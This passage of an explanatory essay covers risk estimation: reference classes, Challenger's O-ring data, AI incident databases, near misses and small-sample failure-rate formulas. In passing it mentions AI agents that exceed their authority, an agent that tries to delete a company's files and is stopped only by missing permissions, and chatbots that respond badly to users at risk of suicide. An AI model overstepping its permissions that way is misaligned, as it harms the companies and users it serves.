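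Matching on cause is the best of these rules for finding relevant cases, but it tends to underestimate the total risk because people leave out causes they haven't thought of. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. They find a similar gap in nuclear power. An early study of American reactors predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, but the world has had three in about 15,000, which is about four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues classify only the Fukushima accident as coming from a known kind of risk, so known causes produced about as many accidents as the study predicted. Three accidents are not many, but together with the Shuttle they are a good reason to check any risk estimate added up from known causes against the overall failure rate of a broader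 class.

### RiskLens: finding similar AI incidents

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a system that tries to automate part of this choice for AI products. A user describes a product, and the system ranks past incidents by how relevant they are to it. Its collection contains 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. The first version compares them on eight features:

- the type of technology, such as computer vision
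- the class of model
- the field of application, such as health care
- the deployment setting, such as a mobile app
- the scale of operation
- the intended users
- the way users interact with it
- the type of output

The system adds up the weighted features that match and also factors in how similar the two descriptions are. Technology type has the largest weight, followed by field of application, but a useful precedent can come from a different field. For a digital wallet, the system returned an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A method that compared only the wording of the descriptions returned a dispute over training images.

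Tang and colleagues then watched 21 people with AI experience use the system to assess a product. The participants kept raising considerations that the eight features left out. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent hardly applies to a company that already obtains it. The researchers added 13 features:

- on the harm: its category, the vulnerable groups affected, and how and how fast it spreads
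- on the cause and remedies: the failure mechanism, existing safeguards, and the cost and feasibility of mitigation
- on the law: the country and the regulations that apply
- on the data: their type, source and visibility

The first version's suggestion beat the wording-only method's in 86.2% of comparisons, and the expanded version's did so in 91.4%. The judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had also assigned the features and produced the relevance scores used to train the system, so a high win rate partly means that the system learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons by hand, with a second checking, and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%. That is reassuring about GPT-4o's judgement in ordinary cases, but the sample is small and the researchers were checking their own system. The rise to 91.4% is hard to interpret because the researchers changed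 the judging criteria as well as the features.

A bigger limitation is that nobody tested whether the suggested incidents went on to happen in the products. The weights therefore reflect GPT-4o's relevance judgments, which may not track what makes failures recur. In the expanded version, the failure mechanism ranks tenth of 21 features, well below the deployment setting. For a product that hasn't failed, the mechanism also has to be guessed from the product's description. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recording a safeguard's presence doesn't show whether it would stop a particular failure. RiskLens is a promising way to find cases that a designer might have overlooked, but it can't give a failure rate because it ranks incidents without counting how often similar products worked.

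### The dispute over the outside view

Some writers on AI have argued for years about whether reference classes can help predict the effects of unprecedented technology. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used past leaps in economic growth as a reference class for the "singularity", a predicted leap in the pace of change once machines match or exceed human intelligence. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If another leap multiplied the growth rate by a similar factor, the economy would double every few weeks or months. Hanson expected this growth to be spread across many firms and places, as in the past.

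Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that a single AI might improve itself and outpace everyone else. He objected to Hanson's class because human brains had stayed much the same through farming and industry, while AI would change the intelligence doing the inventing. This is a strong objection about what causes the leaps. Hanson's class also contained only two leaps, or three counting the emergence of humans, which is too few to show how much such leaps vary.

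In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for everyday predictions, such as when students will finish their essays, provided the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. He complained that people invoked it in harder cases to avoid discussing the details. That complaint is fair when someone names a class and then refuses to hear why the new case may be different. But his condition doesn't settle which past cases count, because people still have to agree on which differences matter. If they use the condition to dismiss every precedent, they are left with the inside view, which is least trustworthy when nobody has experience of the task.

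Yudkowsky called the habit of answering one reference class with another "reference class tennis". In debates over cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, for example, sceptics class it with promises of eternal life, none of which has visibly come true, while defenders class it with heart transplants and resuscitation, which save people whom earlier doctors would have given up for dead. Both classes are real, but each side picked one whose success rate it already knew and liked. A better test would be to collect old forecasts about distant technologies, including failed ones, and count how many came true.

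The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term had become too vague to be useful. People were applying it to reference-class forecasting, but also to extending a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting strange ideas and correcting for a suspected bias. Some of these other methods may be good, but evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't support them. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method, which would make much of the argument about AI clearer. For instance, when OpenAI's leaders compare AI safeguards with seat belts, they are drawing an analogy with one technology, and the research on reference-class forecasting doesn't support it.

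### Practical checks

The simplest protection against choosing a convenient class is to fix the class before looking up its failure rate. For an AI agent, an assessor might write down "agents that can use the internet and act without human approval of each step", along with the period and the definition of failure, and only then count the failures. Often the assessor already knows roughly what the count will be. In that case, somebody who hasn't seen the outcomes can decide which cases belong in the class, using descriptions written before the systems ran.

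Assessors should also report the rates for several plausible classes. If all the rates lead to the same decision, nobody has to settle which class is right. Averaging the rates is a poor substitute because the result depends on the type of average. For the 1 in 24 from the solid-rocket record and NASA's 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 48, while the geometric average (the square root of their product) is about 1 in 1,550. Either side can also shift the average by adding classes that favor its view.

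If the classes lead to different decisions, the assessor should identify the feature responsible and look for evidence about it. At NASA, that feature was the extra care supposedly taken over crewed flights, so the managers should have had to show how much that care reduced booster failures. In California's case against OpenAI, the state points to the company's culture, while OpenAI points to a problem common to all the major laboratories. The assessor should therefore compare how often agents from different laboratories exceed their authority when given similar tasks and access and the same number of attempts. If OpenAI's agents do so much more often, its own record is the better class. If the rates are about equal, the industry's record is just as relevant and contains many more cases.

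## Recording failures, successes and near misses

An assessor comparing how often agents from different laboratories exceed their authority also needs to know how often they stay within it. News stories seldom report that, so most people who argue about AI have only a list of failures. Such a list gives no failure rate, and it can hide the conditions in which failures happen, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch.

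### The flights missing from the plot

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of Challenger's boosters. On 27 January 1986, people from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, spent three hours on the telephone discussing whether cold would stop the rings from sealing. The forecast for the launch was 31°F (about −1°C), and no Shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F. They had a plot of O-ring damage against temperature, but it covered only the seven flights with damage, because they thought the undamaged flights held no information about the effect of temperature. The points formed a rough U, with the most damage at the cold and warm ends, and people concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Some engineers still wanted to wait for warmer weather, but Thiokol recommended launching. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley described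 the plot in a 1989 paper, and Cherry reprints the paper's introduction in *Challenger*.

Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 earlier flights with data on these joints:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 16% |

Damage was much more common on cold flights. Four of the seven damaged flights were cold and three were warm, but there had been nearly five times as many warm flights as cold ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all of the four coldest is about 1 in 250. That figure exaggerates the evidence a little, because the dividing line between cold and warm was drawn from the same data, but the evidence is still strong. The plot showed only the damaged flights, so the people on the telephone could not use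 it to work out what share of cold flights had damage, which was what they needed to know.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported O-ring damage on 3 of 20 warm flights instead of 3 of 19. The extra flight is apparently one whose boosters sank at sea, so nobody could inspect the O-rings. Counting that flight as undamaged barely changes the result here, but it treats missing data as a success.

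The National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's methods later fitted a curve to the full record. At the test pressure used on recent flights, the chance *p* that hot gas erodes the main ring in a joint at *t* degrees Fahrenheit is given by:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = 8.3 − 0.17*t*

This gives about 3% at 70°F and 95% at 31°F. The second figure has a wide 90% confidence interval, from 50% to 100%, because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Erosion alone would not destroy a Shuttle. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with at least 2% at 60°F. They made this estimate after the accident, but used only data NASA had before the launch.

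### Yampolskiy's timeline of AI failures

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) contains a well-known timeline of 16 AI failures. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and his co-author seems to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker. The timeline starts in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, which couldn't solve real-world problems, and ends in 2016 with cases such as a fatal self-driving car crash and a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter. Ten of the entries date from 2015 and 2016. Yampolskiy called the trend exponential and predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable. He repeated the prediction in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018).

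The timeline can't show how often AI systems fail, because Yampolskiy included only the first occurrence of each kind of failure. A thousand more deaths in self-driving cars would add nothing to it. We would expect it to grow whenever people put AI to new uses, because a single mistake by even a reliable program in a new job would add an entry.

Yampolskiy's method of finding cases also favours recent years. Many of his sources are news stories on the web, and his list has no cases between 1984 and 2009. A longer version in Mind Matters (2020) adds a story-writing program from 1977, so the first list missed at least one early case. The longer version also links the timeline's shape to the "AI winter", a period when interest in the field collapsed. If that explains the gap, the timeline partly reflects how much AI development was under way.

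What counts as AI changes too. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, note that companies are keener to call their products AI in some years than in others. They therefore cast "a wide net" and include a design flaw in Intel's chips and a digital exchange that lost $137 million when the only person with the master password died. They also include Chinese censorship software that worked as its makers intended, because many Western observers would consider the result harmful. This is a reasonable way to collect warnings for designers, but a count that includes such cases doesn't measure how often AI fails.

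The timeline does not give the number of times each system was used. One of the failures it lists for 2016 is a game of Go that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo lost to a leading professional. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and the same paper lists that victory as an example of progress.

The evidence that failures are becoming more serious is also weak. The third-oldest entry on the list, a Soviet early-warning system's false report of a nuclear attack in 1983, could have led to far more deaths than any other.

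Yampolskiy draws the broader lesson that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." If each use has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in ten million uses is above 99.99%. The lesson is therefore true of almost any machine that people use often enough, so it doesn't help distinguish good machines from bad ones. His prediction may still be right for a different reason. People give more capable systems more tasks and more access, so a failure can do more damage. A list of 16 incidents adds little to this causal argument.

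### Three databases, three definitions

The number of reported incidents rose after 2016. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The database collects media reports, and anyone can submit one.

More recent figures also show a rise. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July. The incident numbers imply 109 in the three months between. But he warns that many of the latest additions came from editors working through older reports, including a batch from Kosovo, so the 37% rise from the first period to the last partly reflects when editors did the work.

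Two larger collections use software to sort the news. One is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The other is RiskNet, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built from English and Chinese sources. RiskNet is a separate project from RiskLens.

| Collection | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Numbered up to 1,618 by July 2026 | Harms and near harms from AI systems in use |
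| OECD monitor | About 18,935 by November 2026 | Incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could |
| RiskNet, by Zhang and colleagues | 54,386, from news up to the end of 2025 | Reported events with an identifiable actor, AI system and type of incident, plus a time or place |

The largest figure is more than 30 times the smallest. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. For example, the OECD monitor classes a story about funding for AI-enabled weapons as a hazard, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

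RiskNet's total also depends on how its software groups news reports. The software starts with 264,776 reports and merges those that seem to describe the same event. Zhang and colleagues first treated reports A, B and C as one incident if A matched B and B matched C, even if A didn't match C. This put more than 260,000 reports into one incident. They then required every report in a group to match every other, which gave the total of 54,386. In a test on 351 known incidents, the system produced 476 groups. If it splits incidents as often in the full collection, the true number is closer to 40,000.

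Zhang and colleagues warn that their counts reflect media coverage and aren't a complete measure of harm. About two-thirds of the reports come from one commercial feed of negative Chinese news, which starts in October 2023, so RiskNet's yearly incident count could jump at that point even if incidents had not become more common. RiskNet is also a poor guide to whether incidents are becoming more serious, because the model that labelled the full collection chose the correct one of four risk levels only 54% of the time in tests.

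### Why a count can rise

A rising count can have at least four causes: people use AI more, reporters or companies report more failures, database editors count more kinds of event, or the systems get worse. These causes multiply:

*recorded incidents* = *uses* × *failures per use* × *breadth of definition* × *share recorded*

Breadth of definition is the number of events that qualify for every one that qualified in the first year. Here is an invented example:

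| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harmful failures per million uses | 40 | 20 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful failures | 400 | 800 | × 2 |
| Breadth of definition | 1 | 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| Share recorded | 25% | 30% | × 1.2 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 | × 3 |

Recorded incidents have tripled and actual harm has doubled, but each use is half as likely to cause harm. The doubling should matter most to a government that compensates victims, while the halved rate matters to someone predicting what will happen the next time a person uses the system. Recorded incidents would also have tripled if use had grown by 50% and the systems had become twice as dangerous, with no change in reporting or definitions, so the count alone can't show which happened.

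In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate use from harm by estimating how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users sought support. They estimated that users sought support in 4 million conversations in 2024, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, the estimates were 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

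Much of this estimate rests on OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot in both years. They also generalised from OpenAI's grading of its own models, in which the share of bad responses dropped sharply in the second half of 2025. The 2025 rate would equal the 2024 rate if there had been 7.2 million bad responses, 1.8 times their estimate. They thought their harm figures might be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to cover that gap. Their simulation gave a 59% chance that use rose while harm per use fell, a 10% chance that both rose, and a 32% chance that the trends were too weak to classify. So chatbots probably became safer per conversation, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

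They also searched the databases for matching incidents. In the OECD monitor they found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. The AI Incident Database can instead undercount cases, because a single entry can represent thousands. Its 12 matches in 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all from two entries.

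### Missing failures and missing successes

Most failures never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based collections favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm. Attackers don't announce their failed attempts, so nobody knows how many AI-assisted attacks fail for each one that works. New laws will help only a little. The EU requires some companies to report serious incidents to regulators, but regulators don't have to publish the reports. The laws in California and New York cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events.

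A database that misses many failures can still show an accurate trend if the share it misses stays constant. If it always records 5% of failures, its count will double when failures double. But press interest in AI has not stayed constant. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they seem to attract more attention. This suggests that growing coverage of AI explains some of the rise in recorded incidents, though a boom in business stories could also have lowered that share.

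Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases nobody recorded by checking how much two databases overlap. Suppose one database holds 300 incidents, another holds 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 20% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is about 1,000. The two databases together contain 440, so about 560 are missing from both. The method assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. AI incident databases draw on much of the same news, so they overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate would probably be too low.

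Reporting also differs between companies. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more failures than one that doesn't look. If regulators or customers compared companies by raw counts, they would penalize those that report honestly and give companies a reason to stop looking.

Incident databases also leave out the occasions when a system worked, so relying on them can lead to the same mistake as the O-ring plot. Suppose agents with web access account for 60% of recorded incidents but 80% of all uses. They then fail less than half as often as agents without it: (60/80) ÷ (40/20) = 0.375. Someone who saw only the incidents might think that agents with web access fail more often, and keep agents off the web. Web access may not be what makes them safer, since builders may give it to their better agents.

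A company can avoid this by counting all its runs, keeping full details of every failure, and storing the conditions of a random sample of the rest. A sample of a thousand ordinary runs is enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share of ten million had web access.

### Near misses

Someone has to decide whether to record a near miss as a failure or a success. The designers of the space shuttle's booster hadn't expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, so every eroded ring showed that the joint wasn't working as intended. According to a chart in NASA's record of the accident, there was erosion in 6 of 171 field joints, the type that later failed on Challenger, but the main ring "sealed effectively even with erosion" in every field joint examined. In one joint of another type, the main ring failed to seal and only the backup held, and the chart describes the backup as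 having sealed effectively too.

As the damage grew, managers became willing to accept more of it. A member of the Commission put this to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, and he agreed. Mulloy said a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, more than twice the worst erosion seen in that type of joint. But earlier flight reviews had accepted a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches against a limit of 0.095, a margin of about 5%.

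Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations make decisions, tested this way of thinking in experiments published in 2008. They asked people to judge the manager of a space mission, varying the outcome but not the manager's decisions. People rated the manager about as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when it simply succeeded, and much more highly than when it failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk, because they thought the risk was smaller. Judging a fictional manager is much easier than running a launch, but NASA's treatment of the O-rings fits the same pattern.

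Counting each near miss as a full failure would be wrong too, because the last safeguard did work. A better method multiplies the chances along the path to disaster, as the National Academies committee did for one field joint at 31°F:

1. The main ring erodes: 0.95.
2. Gas gets past the eroded ring: 0.292.
3. The gas erodes the backup ring: 0.286.
4. The eroded backup ring fails: unknown.

The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to about 0.08. No backup ring had ever failed, so the probability of the fourth step had to come from engineering judgement. If it was 25%, the committee's 90% range for the probability of losing at least one of the six field joints was 1% to 12%. Most of what anyone knew about the path to disaster came from the near misses, although they couldn't show how likely the last step was. If they were coded as successes, the record would show 23 flights and no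 failures.

AI databases often put near misses in the same category as worries about the future. An agent that tries to delete a company's files and is blocked because it lacks permission has come close to causing harm. The attempt may be recorded as "potential" harm alongside a story about funding for new weapons, though only the attempt shows how an AI system behaves. Recording more near misses also means more false alarms, so someone has to decide how serious an event must be before it triggers a warning. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* proposes a way to calculate the best threshold.

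### What a usable record contains

Mengesha and colleagues suggest fixing the question before counting anything, in the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [events] per [period]?" For agents, this might be "Among runs in which an agent could use the internet, how many included an unauthorised login per month?" To answer it, a record needs:

- the system's version, and the tools and permissions it had
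- the total number of runs, including uneventful ones
- the conditions of the failed runs and of a sample of the others
- the definition of a failure, and the date of any change to it
- the outcome: harm, near miss or neither
- for a near miss, which safeguards failed and which one stopped the harm
- how serious the harm was, and how serious it could have been
- when the event happened and when someone recorded it
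- who found it, and whether they were looking for it
- which reports describe the same event
- whether anyone has designed, installed and tested a repair

The last field matters because people sometimes mark a problem as solved when they have only started work on it. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, so it didn't come up as an open problem at the review for Challenger's launch five days later. Mulloy later called closing it an error.

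## Estimating a failure rate from few failures or none

When failures are rare, dividing failures by trials can give absurd results. The Shuttle had 24 successful flights before Challenger's last launch, so this method gives a risk of zero. Statisticians have better formulas, but each relies on assumptions, which matter most when there are few failures or none.

### Three formulas

Suppose a system has failed *f* times in *n* trials. The formulas below assume that every trial had the same chance of failure and that no trial affected another.

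The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the oldest of them in the eighteenth century:

*estimated rate* = (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Laplace assumed that, before the trials, every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. The formula averages all these rates, weighting each by how plausible it is after the trials. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no real trials, the estimate is therefore 50%, which is unreasonably high for a new airliner.

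Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a different starting point, which leads to:

*estimated rate* = (*f* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1)

Jeffreys gave more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, which suits systems that nearly always work or nearly always fail. His formula adds one imaginary trial and counts it as half a failure.

The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of an estimate, and it applies only when there have been no failures. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

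*upper 95% limit* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule needs no assumption about which rates were likely beforehand, so it doesn't by itself show that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Adding Laplace's assumption leads to almost exactly that conclusion.

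| Record | Failures ÷ trials | Laplace | Jeffreys | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 24 trials | 0% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| 0 failures in 100 trials | 0% | 0.98% | 0.50% | 3% |
| 1 failure in 100 trials | 1% | 1.96% | 1.49% | 4.7% |

The last limit comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with one failure the 3 becomes about 4.7.

The top row is the Shuttle's record before Challenger. The Shuttle's final loss rate was 1.5%, so Jeffreys's formula came closest, though a single case can't show which formula is better in general.

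A long record usually makes the starting assumption unimportant. With 50 failures in 1,000 trials, Laplace's formula gives 5.09% and Jeffreys's gives 5.04%. But if there are no failures, Laplace's estimate stays at about twice Jeffreys's, however long the record gets. Anyone who quotes a rate from a clean record should therefore state which formula they used.

### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had carried passengers since 1976 without a fatal accident when one crashed near Paris on 25 July 2000. In an article from the following week, reposted as *Aircraft Safety Statistics*, a journalist wrote that the crash had turned it from the safest plane on earth into the most dangerous, "statistically speaking". AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* lists one fatal event in about 80,000 flights, or 12.5 per million. Concorde flew little after the crash, so 80,000 is close enough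 for the record before it as well:

| Fatal accidents per million flights | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents ÷ flights | 0 | 12.5 |
| Jeffreys | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| Laplace | 12.5 | 25 |
| Upper 95% limit | 37 | 59 |

One crash moved Concorde from best to worst on the simple rate of crashes per flight. The upper limit for its true crash rate rose by only about 60%, because 80,000 flights without a crash were never enough to show that the plane was very safe.

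We can also compare how well the record fits particular rates. If Concorde's true rate had been 1 per million, it would have had a 92% chance of completing 80,000 flights safely. At 12.5 per million, the chance would have been 37%. The clean record therefore favoured the lower rate by 2.5 to 1, which is weak evidence. After the crash, the record favoured the higher rate by 5 to 1. That is a large change for one event, but it doesn't rule out the lower rate. AirSafe Journal noted that Concorde had the highest rate of the models it listed and by far the fewest flights, and questioned whether the rate was a fair measure of the risk.

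The near misses were more informative. Tyrepress' *Concorde “Had History Of Tyre Failures”* reported that French investigators had found that tyres burst on the runway 57 times since 1976, and that bursts damaged fuel tanks at least six times before the crash. In the crash, a burst tyre led to a fuel fire. BEA and AAIB, the French and British accident investigators, wrote that the destruction of a tyre was "not an improbable event" on Concorde but had never before caused such a fire.

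An assessor in early 2000 could have estimated the risk of a fatal fire by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it, as the National Academies committee did for the O-rings. Tyres had damaged a tank six times, or about once in 13,000 flights. None of the six cases had led to a fire, so Jeffreys's formula puts the chance of one at 0.5/7, or 7%. Multiplying the two gives about 5 fatal fires per million flights from this cause alone. The 7% is little more than a guess, and we know to look at tyres only because of the crash, but the estimate would have been a better warning than a count of zero fatal accidents.

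### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Let *R* be the chance of driving one mile without a death, and *C* the level of confidence required. If nobody dies in *n* miles, then:

*C* = 1 − *R*^*n*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*)

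American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes *R* equal to 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(*R*) is −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles, which is the rule of three solved for the number of miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This result would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on their death rate of about 200 times the human rate. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so about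 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to prove a 20% improvement relies on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is weak here because RAND's calculation implies about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the bell curve to be a reasonable approximation. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the bell curve.

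Software engineers ran into the same problem decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed a requirement that critical systems in airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

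Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and we begin, much as Laplace did, by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours is then:

*chance of no failure* = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so a test with no failures gives even odds that the program will run for as long again without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first need to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

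Debugging doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first and leave the rare ones. In data on large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A one-year test would almost certainly miss any particular such fault, but a program with 1,000 of them would fail about once every five years.

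Developers can speed up testing by putting a car through difficult situations instead of waiting for them to arise on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the remaining risk is unknown after such tests. To estimate it, testers also need to know how often each situation arises in ordinary driving.

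### Adding evidence from before the tests

Testers know something about a car's design before they test it, so perhaps they can start with some confidence and drive fewer miles, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that the necessary confidence may be very high. In one of their examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, and the tester wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the tester must have believed before the test that the chance was about 46%, so the test added almost nothing to the tester's confidence.

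A builder's past successes justify only limited confidence in the next system. If a development method has produced five safe systems out of five, Laplace's formula gives a 1/7 chance (14%) that the sixth will be unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the sixth system resembles the first five.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, rather than assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. The method then calculates the worst conclusion compatible with those beliefs.

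Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car causes at most one hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do. In the worst case, the other 10% is the probability that the car is only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, since a test without deaths is least able to rule that out. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by about 2.1. This requires 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the test must multiply them by 171, which requires 476 million miles without a death.

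The saving depends on the first assessor already being 90% confident before the car had driven a mile. The driving raised this only to 95%, so if the 90% was unjustified, most of the final confidence is too. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on a simple, separate safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional methods. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers defended their approach as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, because nobody would develop a car without taking precautions first. That is a good reason to count the precautions as evidence, but it doesn't show how much confidence they justify.

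Deaths during the test lengthen it. To establish a 20% improvement on human drivers after 43 deaths, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles, roughly 16 times Kalra and Paddock's figure, even for an assessor who started out 90% confident. Those deaths would be very unlikely if the car were 100 times safer than a human driver, so they weaken the belief that had shortened the test.

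All these calculations also assume that the car stays the same, so after a software update it is unclear how many of the old miles still count toward the estimate.

### When the trials depend on one another

A hundred trials may provide much less evidence if many of them repeat the same task. Suppose testers give an AI agent 10 tasks and run each one 10 times. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, they have only 10 independent observations. If they see no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%, compared with 3% for 100 independent trials.

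Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor slightly doubts that the tests are independent. In the extreme case of dependence, every test in a series has the same result as the first. A program with a failure rate of 1% then has a 99% chance of passing the whole series, however many tests it contains. Results could be this dependent if the tests were all too easy, or if the software that marks them missed errors.

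Because of this possibility, confidence can fall as successes accumulate. Here is an invented example. An assessor considers three possibilities before testing:

- The system is good, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the tests are independent: 90%.
- The system is bad, with a failure rate of 1 in 100, and the tests are independent: 5%.
- The system is equally bad, but all the tests will have the same result: 5%.

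After 1,000 successes, the chance that the system is good rises to about 95%, because a bad system would almost certainly have failed at least one independent test. That chance falls to 87% after 100,000 successes and to below 0.1% after a million. Even a good system should fail about ten times in a million independent tests, so a perfect record over that many suggests that something is wrong with the tests.

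Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall whenever the assessor allowed for the possibility that test results tend to agree. Allowing for the opposite possibility, that a failure makes success on the next test more likely, made little difference. Running the same tests more times doesn't help, so assessors should vary the tests and plant some known failures to see whether the marking catches them.

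### From small failures to large ones

When a record contains no disasters, it is tempting to estimate their frequency from smaller accidents. This works for asteroids. In 2002 the astronomer Peter Brown and his colleagues used satellite records of meteors exploding in the atmosphere to estimate how often objects of different energies hit the Earth. They found that the number of impacts per year with at least *E* kilotons of energy is roughly:

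*N* = 3.7 × *E*^−0.9

This gives about one impact a year at 5 kilotons. At 10 megatons, roughly the size of the explosion that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908, it gives one in about 1,000 years, although the satellite data covered less than a decade.

Astronomers can justify the extrapolation because collisions break large asteroids into many smaller ones, so the numbers of large and small objects are related. They can also check the curve by counting craters on the Moon and large asteroids seen through telescopes. Even so, after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, Brown and others argued that objects tens of metres across might be up to ten times as common as some earlier estimates implied.

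Software has no comparable law. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs fail because of particular, often obscure, combinations of events. An engineer can put more than the normal load on a beam to measure its reserve strength, but a program has no single stress that testers can increase. We can learn almost nothing about whether a reactor's emergency shutdown will work by counting the spelling mistakes on its control screen.

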